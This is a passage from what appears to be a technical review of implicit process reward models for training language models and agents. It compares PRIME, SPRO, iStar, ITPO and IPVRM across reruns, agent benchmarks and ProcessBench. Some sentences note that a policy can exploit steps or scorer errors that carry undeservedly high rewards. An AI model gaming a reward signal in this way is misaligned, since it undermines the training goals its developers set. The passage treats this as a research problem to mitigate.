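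PURE, a method that Wang and colleagues describe in their survey, uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum, because errors in imperfect rewards accumulate when added and the policy can exploit steps with undeservedly high scores. With implicit rewards, errors don't accumulate in the same way, because the sum always reduces to the whole-answer score minus the prefix score. Outcome labels train the whole-answer score directly, and errors in the prefix score mostly add noise. PRIME could therefore work fairly well even if many of its individual token scores were wrong.

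Zhong and colleagues' experiments with preference data suggest the opposite. Their RS-PPO variant, which corresponds to the baseline version if future rewards are simply added up, clearly beat the variant that used only the whole-answer score. They used a frozen DPO model, general requests and PPO with a critic, and any of these could explain why their results differ. But their result means that the algebra alone is not enough to dismiss the value of token scores.

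### Using the policy as its own scorer

Wu, Liang and colleagues remove the separate scorer. In their method, SPRO, the token score is the log-ratio between the policy itself and the model it started from. The process part of the advantage is

Σ_{j=1}^{t} β log [π_θ(y_j)/π_ref(y_j)] − (the average of the same sum at position t in the other answers and this one).

Unlike PRIME, SPRO adds up the scores up to and including the current token, and it compares each token only with tokens at the same position. It leaves answers that have already ended out of the average, then adds the result to GRPO's outcome advantage. Wu and colleagues say PRIME biases its estimates by pooling the scores from all positions into one average.

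They argue that a separate scorer is unnecessary because training moves the policy toward the optimal one, so the policy's own log-ratios should be more accurate than a separate model's. Otherwise, they reason, the separate model would be the better policy. Yuan and colleagues' results contradict that inference, since the best scorer among their four models was the worst at solving problems and the worst scorer was the best.

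A more basic difficulty is that SPRO's process term tends to reinforce earlier changes to the policy, whether or not they were useful. Only the outcome term can distinguish useful changes from useless ones. Suppose earlier updates have raised a token's probability from 20% to 30%. Its log-ratio is now positive, so the process term tends to raise the probability again. The scores of earlier tokens and the average over answers act as baselines, so on average the process term acts as the usual drift penalty with its sign reversed, pushing the policy further from the reference model at each prefix.

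In an ablation, Wu and colleagues combined the policy's own log-ratios with PRIME's way of averaging, and accuracy fell from 35.6% at step 120 to 11.4% at step 160. With cumulative sums, training lasted longer, but accuracy then fell from 38.4% to 11.1% between steps 400 and 412. The full method, which compares tokens at the same position, was still stable at step 596, with 39.9% accuracy. That comparison evidently matters a great deal, though the paper doesn't establish why.

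In the main comparison, SPRO averaged 36.6% on seven benchmarks after 432 training steps, compared with 33.4% for PRIME and 32.3% for GRPO. Its answers were nearly a third shorter than GRPO's, which made each training step faster. The headline 12.9% improvement over GRPO is a relative gain, from an average of 34.2% to 38.6%, on a different set of six benchmarks, using each method's best test scores.

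*EP-GRPO* also relies on the policy's own log-ratio. It is designed partly to get a signal from problems where every answer has the same grade, which PRIME's filter discards.

### Reruns on other models

Wu and colleagues' comparison is also a test of PRIME by a separate team, as is one by Gao and colleagues. Both teams were promoting rival methods, so they had less reason to tune PRIME carefully. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and GRPO is the version with outcome rewards alone. Each team used its own benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

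| Starting model | Team | Start | GRPO | PRIME | SPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-SFT (Qwen) | Wu and colleagues | 27.6 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Gao and colleagues | 11.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gao and colleagues | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Wu and colleagues | 20.4 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gao and colleagues | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
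| Llama-3.2-3B | Gao and colleagues | 9.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

PRIME beat GRPO on all three Qwen-based models, by 0.7 to 1.1 points, and lost on all three Llama models, by 0.1 to 0.6. These margins are smaller than the 1.7 points that Cui and colleagues found with GRPO. They are also small enough for chance to matter, since Gao and colleagues did not repeat runs with different random seeds. Averaging eight attempts per problem reduced measurement noise but not the variation between training runs.

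The split between model families is suggestive because Cui and colleagues used only a Qwen-based model when they compared PRIME with outcome rewards alone. Low starting accuracy could partly explain the split. If a model rarely solves a problem in four attempts, few problems pass the filter and the scorer has few correct answers to learn from. But Qwen3-0.6B also started with low accuracy, and PRIME helped it slightly.

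Wu and colleagues' rerun on Eurus-2-7B-SFT is the closest to a replication, since it used the original starting model and training data. PRIME outperformed GRPO only in mathematics. On the two coding benchmarks, it was about half a point behind, whereas Cui and colleagues had seen small gains there over RLOO. Both methods also scored well below the original results. PRIME reached 33.4% after 432 steps, compared with 41.7% after 320 in the original run. Learning rates and other settings differed, so the lower scores don't refute the original result, but they do suggest that PRIME's advantage is sensitive to how the training is set up.

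Wu and colleagues also saw a problem they call entropy collapse. PRIME's policy assigned so much probability to its top choice for each next token that it almost stopped sampling alternatives, and a policy has little left to learn from when its answers barely vary. Cui and colleagues may have run into the same problem when they applied PRIME directly to base models without fine-tuning them first. The 7B model overtook Qwen's instruction-tuned version within 32 steps, but progress stalled after about 50, which they tentatively attribute to less varied answers.

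Gao and colleagues also used an implicit PRM's scores in GRPO, with a different formula from PRIME's. This lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score from 14.5% to 13.3% and raised Llama-3.2-1B's from 4.2% to 4.5%, whereas PRIME had the opposite effect on each model. It is hard to conclude from such small, inconsistent effects that implicit rewards suit either model family particularly well.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with PRIME and SPRO, but its PRIME results repeat those in the SPRO paper, so the comparison adds less new evidence than it appears to. The paper's own experiments are more informative about frozen scorers. The method takes an existing PRM, estimates how much each token influenced the score of its step, and gives the more influential tokens a larger share of the reward or penalty. Adding this to GRPO raised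 the average score on seven benchmarks from 48.0% to 53.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 26.4% to 35.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The PRM needed no further training, so a run of several hundred steps can succeed with a fixed scorer. The outcome reward and a small drift penalty probably limited how far the policy could exploit the PRM's errors. The gains are also much larger than those in any of the PRIME reruns, and they extend to a Llama model. However, this PRM was explicit, and the two methods were tested under different conditions.

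### Use beyond research experiments

PRIME is easy to try because the open-source training library veRL includes an implementation, which Gao and colleagues used. Evidence from large models is scarce. Cui and colleagues ran PRIME on models of up to 32B parameters, but without an outcome-only comparison at that size. The largest model tested was 14B for SPRO and 8B for Gao and colleagues. None of these papers reports a commercial model trained with implicit process rewards. Cui and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the industry's leading models relied mainly on verifiable outcome rewards, and that dense rewards had yet to bring them meaningful progress.

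The need for outcome labels also restricts PRIME. Its cross-entropy loss accepts any grade between 0 and 1, and its own reward for code is a fraction, so *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) is slightly too strict in describing it as applicable only to tasks with binary outcomes. But every round needs new grades for the policy's latest answers, and those grades are much easier to get when a program can check the result than when a person has to.

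## Do the rewards still hold for agents in an unpredictable environment?

Most of the results so far concern text that a model writes by itself, where the next state is the current text plus one token. An agent writes only part of the text. After each of its messages, a tool returns a result or an error, or a user replies, and the same message can get different responses.

Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, find that the log-ratio no longer recovers the reward when the environment is unpredictable, but it still equals the optimal policy's advantage. They call this quantity "progress advantage" and compute it from pairs of existing checkpoints, without training a scorer.

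### How random replies change the formula

Nothing changes while the agent is still writing a message. When the message ends, its value depends on a reply that has not yet arrived, so the next prefix's value becomes an average over possible replies:

β log [π∗(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + E[V∗(s′)] − V∗(s) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s).

E is the average over the environment's replies, and Q∗(s, a) is the value of the state once the agent has chosen a. The proof is the same as for plain text, with E[V∗(s′)] in place of V∗(s′). Nobody needs to know how likely each reply is, because the optimal policy's probabilities already reflect it. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) traces its version of the underlying identity, which uses log-probabilities without a reference model, to work by Ziebart in 2010.

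Solving for the reward and adding up over a whole run gives

Σ r(s_t, a_t) = Σ β log [π∗(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + Σ ( V∗(s_t) − E[V∗(s_{t+1})] ).

In plain text, the intermediate values in the last sum cancel and leave only the value at the prompt, but they don't cancel when the environment's replies are unpredictable. Each reply leaves a remainder, V∗(s_{t+1}) − E[V∗(s_{t+1})], which is the value after the actual reply minus the average over all possible replies. This remainder measures the agent's luck. The total reward is the sum of the log-ratios, the value at the prompt and the remainders, and the remainders can't be computed from the two models' probabilities.

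### A tool that works half the time

Suppose an agent can either call a tool or give up. The tool works half the time. When it works, the agent reports the result and earns a reward of 1. If the tool fails or the agent gives up, the reward is 0. The reference model chooses each option half the time, and β is 1.

Calling the tool is worth 0.5 on average and giving up is worth 0, so V∗ at the start is log(0.5e^0.5 + 0.5) = 0.281. The optimal policy calls the tool 62.2% of the time.

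| What happens | Reward | Log-ratio | Value at the start | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool, which works | 1 | +0.219 | 0.281 | +0.5 |
| Calls the tool, which fails | 0 | +0.219 | 0.281 | −0.5 |
| Gives up | 0 | −0.281 | 0.281 | 0 |

The call gets the same credit whether or not the tool works. That makes sense for judging the decision, which was equally good in both cases, but it doesn't help identify the successful run. In principle, then, progress advantage is better suited to judging an agent's choices than to predicting its results.

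Scorers trained on outcomes have a related problem. Yuan and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 still holds if the average also covers the environment's replies, since their probabilities are the same under both models and cancel. But a reply adds nothing to the log-ratio, so the soft average of the final score must be the same just after a reply as just before it. The scorer therefore can't systematically give higher totals to runs in which the tool happened to work, even though those runs tend to have better outcome labels. *SWEET-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents for collaborative tasks, proves that preferences between whole runs can train an advantage function, but only when each action has one definite result.

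### Do real checkpoints meet the conditions?

The theorem requires an optimal policy for the penalised objective and the reference model from that objective. Most of the pairs Oh and colleagues use consist of a company's final model and its base model, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Supervised fine-tuning and other training usually come between the two, so the log-ratio also reflects changes in style and format. Only the Olmo 3 pair uses an intermediate checkpoint, from just after DPO. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of near-optimality is hard to test without the full training details. Even if it held, the advantage would be for the reward the company used in training, which may differ from success at a given agent task, such as airline customer service.

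Many training runs also have no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping, as in PPO, has an effect similar to that penalty. They prove that if each token's probability ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2, which is 0.02 for ε = 0.2.

However, that proof uses the probability ratio between the policy and the original reference model, while PPO uses the ratio between the policy and the one that generated the latest data, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a training method for robotics agents, compares the policy with each round's starting weights and adds no KL term. Changes can therefore accumulate across rounds, and a token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten rounds ends up 6.2 times as likely. The bound also shows only that a policy is close to the reference,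 which doesn't make it optimal for a penalised objective.

A direct comparison of actions raises further doubts. Log-ratios favour the trained model's own actions on average, so if they measured the quality of steps, those actions should usually be better than the reference model's. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO and sampling 16 actions from the old and new models in the same situations.

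In FrozenLake, a grid game where the researchers could calculate the exact value of every move, the new model's actions were better on average than the old model's in only 42.8% of situations, and in a multi-turn coding task, in 46.8%. A log-ratio between these two models would therefore often favour actions that were no better. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action, the new model's next choice was better than the old model's in 65.7% of cases in FrozenLake and 67.3% in coding. So reinforcement learning can make an agent more successful by teaching it to recover from mistakes, without improving its typical step.

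### Choosing among eight attempts

Oh and colleagues tested progress advantage on five benchmarks with models from four families: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. For best-of-8, they used four benchmarks:

- BFCLv4 requires exact sequences of tool calls.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop.
- AgentDojo covers office, banking and travel tasks.
- The airline part of τ²-bench has a simulated customer.

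The table gives success rates in percent, first for Gemma 4 (4B), then for Qwen3.5-9B. ThinkPRM is a process reward model trained on mathematics, and DeepConf identifies the steps where the agent was least confident.

| Benchmark | Random choice from the eight | One attempt at temperature zero | ThinkPRM-14B | DeepConf, lowest 10% of steps | Progress advantage | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
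| BFCLv4 | 17.5 / 38.5 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 19.0 / 40.0 | 15.5 / 34.5 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 22.0 / 48.0 |
| WebShop | 41.6 / 26.4 | 32.0 / 21.0 | 43.0 / 33.0 | 35.0 / 30.0 | 45.0 / 42.0 | 53.0 / 49.0 |
| AgentDojo | 38.8 / 89.0 | 48.5 / 94.8 | 44.3 / 88.7 | 30.9 / 86.6 | 43.3 / 91.8 | 48.5 / 94.8 |
| Airline | 34.5 / 64.8 | 34.0 / 60.0 | 28.0 / 58.0 | 28.0 / 72.0 | 48.0 / 72.0 | 58.0 / 78.0 |
| Average | 33.1 / 54.7 | 33.4 / 54.6 | 33.6 / 54.9 | 27.4 / 55.8 | 38.8 / 62.1 | 45.4 / 67.5 |

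On average, progress advantage beat the best other scorer by 5.2 points with Gemma and 6.3 with Qwen. Its gain over a single attempt at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable token, came entirely from WebShop and the airline tasks. On BFCLv4 the two scored the same, and on AgentDojo the single attempt did better and took an eighth as much computation to generate. The tests are small, with 100 WebShop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

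Another WebShop test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct included AgentPRM, a step scorer trained on WebShop. AgentPRM picked a successful attempt for 33% of tasks and progress advantage did so for 35%, compared with 31% for a random choice. Oh and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on WebShop using GRPO with a KL penalty, and used the original model as the reference. With this pair, which is closer to the theorem's conditions, progress advantage picked a successful attempt for 38% of tasks.

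### Predicting failure and finding the failing step

To test whether the score predicts failure, the team scored one run per task on τ²-bench and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (chance is 0.5). On the airline tasks, progress advantage averaged 0.78 across four models, compared with 0.67 for the best confidence measure and 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. On 114 retail tasks it averaged 0.69, while Claude reached 0.82. The introduction's claim that progress advantage predicts success better than every baseline, including the judge, is therefore true of the airline average but not of the retail tasks.

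The airline results are very uncertain. Qwen3-14B completed only six of the 50 tasks (12%), and the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general, though progress advantage had the highest estimate for all four models in that analysis.

The score can also predict whether another model's runs succeed. Gemma's log-ratios did so for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. This is useful because the method needs token probabilities from two related checkpoints, which most companies don't release.

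For the third use, the team took 184 failed multi-agent runs from the Who&When benchmark, in which annotators had marked the decisive error, and predicted that this error was at the lowest-scoring step. On runs from the hand-built system, this method was nearly as accurate as AgenTracer, a model trained for the task, but accuracy was low for every method. Errors are also harder to define in agent tasks than in mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark with human step labels, has a neutral label for exploratory steps that neither help nor harm, and finds that language models struggle to tell such steps from errors.

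### How much depends on the settings

Each token has its own progress advantage, so scoring a run takes one rule to combine token scores into step scores and another to combine step scores into a total. Oh and colleagues tried 25 pairs of rules and reported the best pair for each benchmark and model. Predictions were best for airline tasks when they used the highest token score in each step, averaged over steps, and for retail tasks when they used the lowest token score in the last step. Oh and colleagues suggest that a single final tool call often decides a retail task, whereas airline tasks are negotiations. This explanation is plausible, but they chose the rules using the test results, so the main figures are optimistic.

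The paper also tests one fixed rule for each application. Among eight methods, progress advantage still had the best average rank for choosing attempts, although its rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44. For predicting failure, its rank worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, second to Claude. This is still not a clean test, because the fixed rules came from the same results. The paper also contradicts itself about which rule it used for choosing attempts.

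An ablation tested how much the ratio between the trained and reference models adds. With the best of the 25 rules for each setting, progress advantage predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.732. With rules chosen the same way, the trained model's log-probability alone reached 0.679, and the reference model's reached 0.695. The ratio helped, but a single model's log-probabilities already achieved much of that performance.

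Oh and colleagues say the reference model should be neither too close to the trained model nor too far from it. They tested this on airline predictions by blending the weights of Qwen3.5-9B and its base model to make intermediate references. Simple averaging mostly made the predictions worse, while TIES, a merging method designed to reduce interference between weights, improved them for most blends.

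A more controlled experiment used two puzzle games and a known reference, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The team trained this model with reinforcement learning for 200 steps, then selected one of 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles. In Sokoban, where every move has a definite result, progress advantage picked a successful attempt every time when it used the true reference, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With the base model as the reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points. Using a blend of the base and final models as the reference recovered about 60% of the difference.

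In FrozenLake, the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time. All three references improved on random choice by similar amounts, but even the true reference fell far short of perfect choice. We would expect this from the tool example, because the log-ratio leaves out the luck that helps determine which attempts succeed.

### Training a scorer on graded results

Released checkpoints come from general training, but a scorer can also learn directly from an agent's results. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to build such a scorer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The explicit model learned the values of intermediate states, which the team estimated by tree search. The implicit model learned from 16 complete runs per task. Because many agent tasks award partial credit, its loss was the squared difference between a run's log-ratio and that run's graded reward. The third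 method prompted the language model to act as a judge.

The team trained the two reward models on WebShop and two sets of text-based tasks, one on household chores and the other on science experiments. It then tested them on these and on six unfamiliar task sets covering games, planning and tool use. Using the explicit model to choose among five attempts raised the average score from 52.7 to 61.5, the 8.8-point gain reported in the paper's abstract. The average was only 54.7 with the implicit model and 52.1 with the judge. On the science tasks, the implicit model scored 35.4, well below the 48.5 of a single greedy attempt. On planning problems, its choices eventually got worse as the number of candidates increased.

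The implicit model did better when it chose among attempts by an agent already fine-tuned on the three training tasks. It raised success on the household tasks from 71.6 to 94.8, the same as the explicit model, but gained less on WebShop and the science tasks.

The squared-error loss may be part of the problem. Like cross-entropy, it is usually minimized by higher scores than the model can produce, because the graded rewards range from 0 to 1 while log-ratios average at most zero over the reference model's own runs at a task. A separate baseline for each task would remove this conflict, and DPO avoids it by using only differences between runs.

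### Steps instead of tokens

iStar, the method in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, takes the DPO approach. Like PRIME, it trains a scorer alongside the agent. In each round, the agent makes several attempts at a task, a verifier or reward model ranks them, and the scorer trains on pairs of better and worse runs. The step reward is

r(a_t) = β log [π_φ(a_t|history)/π_old(a_t|history)],

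where a_t is a whole message, including its reasoning, π_φ is the scorer and π_old is the agent from just before the update. The reference therefore moves with the agent. iStar standardises the step rewards across all the attempts at a task and adds them, with a weight, to the usual advantage for the final result.

Unlike PRIME, iStar doesn't add the rewards of later steps to the current step's reward. This fits the theory, in which a log-ratio is already an advantage and doesn't need future rewards added. It also keeps the step rewards from collapsing into a bonus for the whole run, as PRIME's do.

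On WebShop, iStar raised RLOO's success rate from 77.4% to 86.5% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. PRIME reached 81.5%, and GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical states, reached 84.1%. On a visual version of Sokoban, iStar raised RLOO's success rate from 86.3% to 91.7%.

The third test was SOTOPIA, where agents pursue social goals in conversation and GPT-4o grades them from 0 to 10. In its hard scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 7.92 with GRPO to 8.06 when talking to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when talking to GPT-4o. The paper describes these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%. The theory is also weakest for SOTOPIA, because the paper's derivation doesn't account for variation in the other speaker's replies.

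Ablations tested the main design choices, with one training run for each version:

| Version | WebShop success | Visual Sokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| With the game's own step penalties | not tested | 87.5 |
| Step rewards added to the outcome reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Token rewards | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Full iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Token rewards helped, but step rewards helped about twice as much. The paper attributes the difference to noise in the token scores, which grows with the length of the agent's run. The size of the gap is uncertain because the full method scored 89.1% here, 2.6 points above its three-run average. *VETTA* (2026) uses both levels, giving each turn an overall advantage and then adjusting it for individual tokens by amounts that average zero over the turn.

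### Turns in a conversation with a user

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, apply the same idea to conversations. Their method, ITPO, trains the scorer with PRIME's cross-entropy loss on whole conversations, then adds up the token scores within each of the agent's turns. A normalised version uses the turn scores R_k only to divide the real outcome R:

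reward for turn k = R · exp(R_k/η) / Σ_j exp(R_j/η).

A small η gives nearly all the reward to the highest-scoring turn, and a large η shares it equally among the turns. The turn rewards always add up to the true outcome, so errors in the scorer can't change the conversation's total. But if the outcome is zero, every turn gets zero, so the rewards don't show where the conversation went wrong.

The tasks were tutoring a student who reveals a mathematics problem bit by bit, writing a document to a user's wishes, and questioning a patient before making a recommendation. Another language model played the user. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLOO. The scores are accuracy for tutoring, BLEU (a measure of overlap with a target text) for writing, and a judge's score for medicine, all out of 100.

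| Division of the reward | Tutoring | Writing | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for the whole conversation | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random split among turns | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Language-model judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| PRIME, by token | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO, by turn | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Normalised ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Turn rewards clearly beat token rewards in writing and medicine. In tutoring, plain ITPO was no better than a single reward for the whole conversation, and only the normalised version improved accuracy. With GRPO, plain ITPO again matched the single reward in tutoring, at 26.4%, and PRIME did better, at 30.2%. The paper reports that the normalised version with RLOO improved tutoring by 34.4%, but on a combined score that penalises long replies, and more than half of that gain came from shorter replies.

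Wang and colleagues also tracked the scores of a fixed set of conversations during training. The ranking of turns settled early, while token scores kept fluctuating, even for function words such as "with". As a check on the rankings, three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. ITPO's highest- and lowest-scoring turns matched 47 of these 64 choices, and the normalised version's matched 48. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58, and 16 matches would be expected by chance.

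## Do the scores locate the step that went wrong?

Picking the best turn in a conversation is partly a matter of opinion. Mathematics allows a stricter test, because ProcessBench labels the first error experts found in each solution. An implicit PRM learns without such labels, which can leave the scores of individual steps almost undetermined.

### Why outcome labels leave the division open

In the two-token example, the totals for all four possible answers determined the credit of every token. Now suppose that only AA and BB appear in the training data. The table compares two models that fit those data equally well. One starts with A 65% of the time, like the optimal policy. The other starts with A half the time, then follows A with another A with probability 0.951, and B with another B with probability 0.350. Each cell gives the credit for the first token, the credit for the second, and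 the total.

| Answer | In the data? | Model that opens with A 65% of the time | Model that opens with A 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | yes | +0.263, +0.380, total +0.643 | 0, +0.643, total +0.643 |
| BB | yes | −0.357, 0, total −0.357 | 0, −0.357, total −0.357 |
| AB | no | +0.263, −0.620, total −0.357 | 0, −2.32, total −2.32 |
| BA | no | −0.357, 0, total −0.357 | 0, +0.262, total +0.262 |

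The cross-entropy and DPO losses depend only on the totals for AA and BB, so each loss is the same for both models. But the 65% model gives the opening A about two fifths of AA's credit, and the 50% model gives it none. Other models could give the opening A anything between −0.05 and +0.50 without changing either total.

Adding BA to the data would determine how the credit is divided. It would rule out the 50% model, which gives this wrong answer a positive score, and the correct totals for BA and BB together give the probability of opening with B, from which every other credit follows. But real datasets leave out nearly all the possible answers, so which of the remaining divisions the model learns depends on its starting weights and on what it learned from other problems. Gao and colleagues call the credit of individual tokens "weakly identified" for this reason, and warn that it may reflect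 formatting or other features that merely accompany success.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports a case of credit ending up in the wrong place. In a preliminary experiment, a model estimated the probability that each prefix contained an error, and training compared the highest estimate with the outcome. Ideally, the estimate would have jumped at the first mistake, but the complete answer is also a prefix, and judging it correctly is enough to predict the outcome. The model soon gave meaningful estimates only for complete answers and a trivial value for all earlier prefixes, so it became an ORM. It used an added output layer instead of log-ratios, which suggests that the labels cause the problem more than the log-ratio does.

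### Gao and colleagues' test

Gao and colleagues also ran the reward models from their best-of-N comparison on ProcessBench. The table gives the average F1 over ProcessBench's four subsets. Q-RM is the explicit model that learns from pairs of answers. EndoRM takes token rewards from the fine-tuned language model itself, without training on right and wrong answers.

| Base model | Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | Implicit PRM, DPO | Q-RM | EndoRM |
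|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 38.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 28.8 |

With Qwen3-0.6B, the standard implicit PRM trails Q-RM by 12.8 points on ProcessBench, although they were only 2 points apart at best-of-N. With Qwen3-8B, the gaps shrink to 3.1 points there and 0.6 at best-of-N (46.7 compared with 47.3). Most of the remaining ProcessBench gap comes from grade-school problems, and the implicit PRM leads 47.8 to 45.2 on the MATH subset.

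The EndoRM results raise more doubt about implicit rewards. On the two smallest models, EndoRM located errors better than the implicit PRM did, even though it was clearly worse at best-of-N. Outcome training had evidently taught these small models something about which answers to choose, but their step scores were no better at finding mistakes than EndoRM's, which needed no such training.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* groups Q-RM with implicit PRMs because both combine token or step scores into one score per answer before computing the loss. Q-RM's labels therefore leave the division of credit just as open, so this ambiguity can't fully explain Q-RM's lead. Something else must help, such as computing scores without relying on the probability of the exact words.

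### A change of format

Gao and colleagues attribute the poor ProcessBench results to a change of format. They first fine-tuned each base model on about 230,000 worked solutions, with tags such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY marking the actions, and then trained the reward models on the fine-tuned model's answers. The best-of-N candidates came from the same fine-tuned model, so they had the same structure. The ProcessBench solutions came from other models and are formatted differently. A scorer that had partly learned which patterns of tags go with success would do well at best-of-N and badly on ProcessBench.

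This is plausible, but Best-of-N tests whole answers in the familiar format, while ProcessBench tests single steps in an unfamiliar one, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Marking the first errors in a sample of the tagged solutions would show how much of the drop is due to the format and how much to the step scores.

The result also depends on how one uses token scores to judge a step. Yuan and colleagues' code adds up the log-ratios from the start of the solution to the end of the step and treats the sigmoid of β times that sum as the probability that the step is correct. Gao and colleagues add up only the log-ratios for tokens inside the step. If three steps score +0.4, −0.3 and +0.1, the running totals are +0.4, +0.1 and +0.2. A threshold of zero then flags no step, because the first step's positive score outweighs the second's negative one. The second step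 does fall below the threshold when each step is scored separately.

With Qwen3-0.6B, separate scoring raised F1 from 23.8 to 25.4 for the cross-entropy model and from 23.2 to 27.8 for the DPO model. The table above uses separate scoring, so it shows the implicit models at their better setting.

### Training every prefix

Gao and colleagues' remedy, IPVRM, keeps the log-ratio but trains it on partial answers as well as complete ones. The score of the first t tokens is

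v̄_t = (β/t) Σ_{i=1}^{t} log [π_φ(y_i|s_i)/π_ref(y_i|s_i)],

where π_φ is the trained scorer, y_i is the i-th token and s_i is the text before it. For an answer of T tokens with outcome label l, the loss is

L = −E[ (1/T) Σ_{t=1}^{T} ( l log σ(v̄_t − m) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(v̄_t + m)) ) ].

This is the cross-entropy loss averaged over all prefixes, with a margin m that pushes the scores of prefixes of right answers above m and those of wrong answers below −m. Gao and colleagues set m to 5 and β to 10. At the 200th token, β/t is 0.05, which equals the β of the standard implicit PRM.

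Every prefix of a failed answer gets the label "failed", including the sound steps before the first mistake. The label records how one attempt ended after that prefix, not whether its last step was valid. In the earlier cosine problem, the model had a 70% chance of success after two sound steps. If it continues from there ten times, the prefix gets about seven "right" labels and three "failed" labels, for an average of 0.7. After the false identity, only about one attempt in ten succeeds, and the average drops to 0.1. The labels are noisy samples of the prefix value, and the drop between the two averages marks the bad step.

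Measurements with another model show that many steps in a failed answer can be helpful. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, estimated the chance of success before and after each of 30,000 steps of mathematical reasoning by Qwen3-1.7B, sampling 128 continuations from each point. In failed solutions, 43.0% of steps lowered the estimated chance of success, but 30.2% raised it. In successful solutions, 32.6% of steps lowered it. The true shares are uncertain because the difference between two estimates can have a standard deviation of up to 0.06, while the average effect of a step was only −0.02 in failed solutions and +0.03 in successful ones.

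The averaging argument also depends on having many attempts from the same prefix, which IPVRM's initial training data rarely provide. The data contain one right and one wrong answer per problem, so each prefix occurs only once after the two diverge. The model has to get its averages from similar prefixes in other problems. Keeping one answer of each kind also makes every problem appear to have a 50% success rate.

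For these reasons and because of the margin, Gao and colleagues do not treat σ(v̄_t) as a calibrated probability. If the model could fit the loss freely, the margin alone would give a prefix with a 55% chance of success a σ of 0.97, and one with a 45% chance a σ of 0.03. In practice the model can't do this, because the limit on high log-ratios applies here too. If half of the reference model's answers are right and each has 100 tokens, the scores of the right ones can average at most 10 × log 2/100, or about 0.07, far below the margin of 5. The scores can still rank prefixes, because the scores of failed answers can fall a long way.

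### How much the remedy helps

IPVRM raised F1 from 25.4 to 39.1 with Qwen3-0.6B and from 42.2 to 45.6 with Qwen3-8B. With the two Llama models, it reached 34.0 and 38.3. It clearly beat the standard implicit PRM on all four base models, but it led Q-RM by less than a point on three of them. Prefix training therefore seems to remove a weakness of implicit rewards without making them much better than explicit ones.

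The margin contributed little. Without it, IPVRM still reached 37.0 with Qwen3-0.6B, so most of the gain must come from the prefix labels, the division by length or the new β. Gao and colleagues do not test these separately.

Scoring each step separately mattered even more for IPVRM than for the older models. It raised F1 from 32.1 to 39.1 on Qwen3-0.6B, even though the loss trains prefix scores rather than step scores. A prefix score is meant to show how likely the solution is to succeed, but finding an error means finding where that likelihood fell.

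Giving early prefixes more weight in the loss, which had lowered best-of-N accuracy, raised F1 from 39.1 to 40.1 with Qwen3-0.6B and from 34.0 to 35.3 with Llama-3.2-1B. Giving late prefixes more weight lowered F1 to 37.2 and 32.4, respectively. The same labels can therefore train a model that is better at ranking final answers or one that is better at finding errors, depending on which prefixes get more weight. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of step-level errors, found that several PRMs trained by other methods were worse at detecting errors in early steps than in late ones, which may be why early weighting helps.

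### Other ProcessBench results

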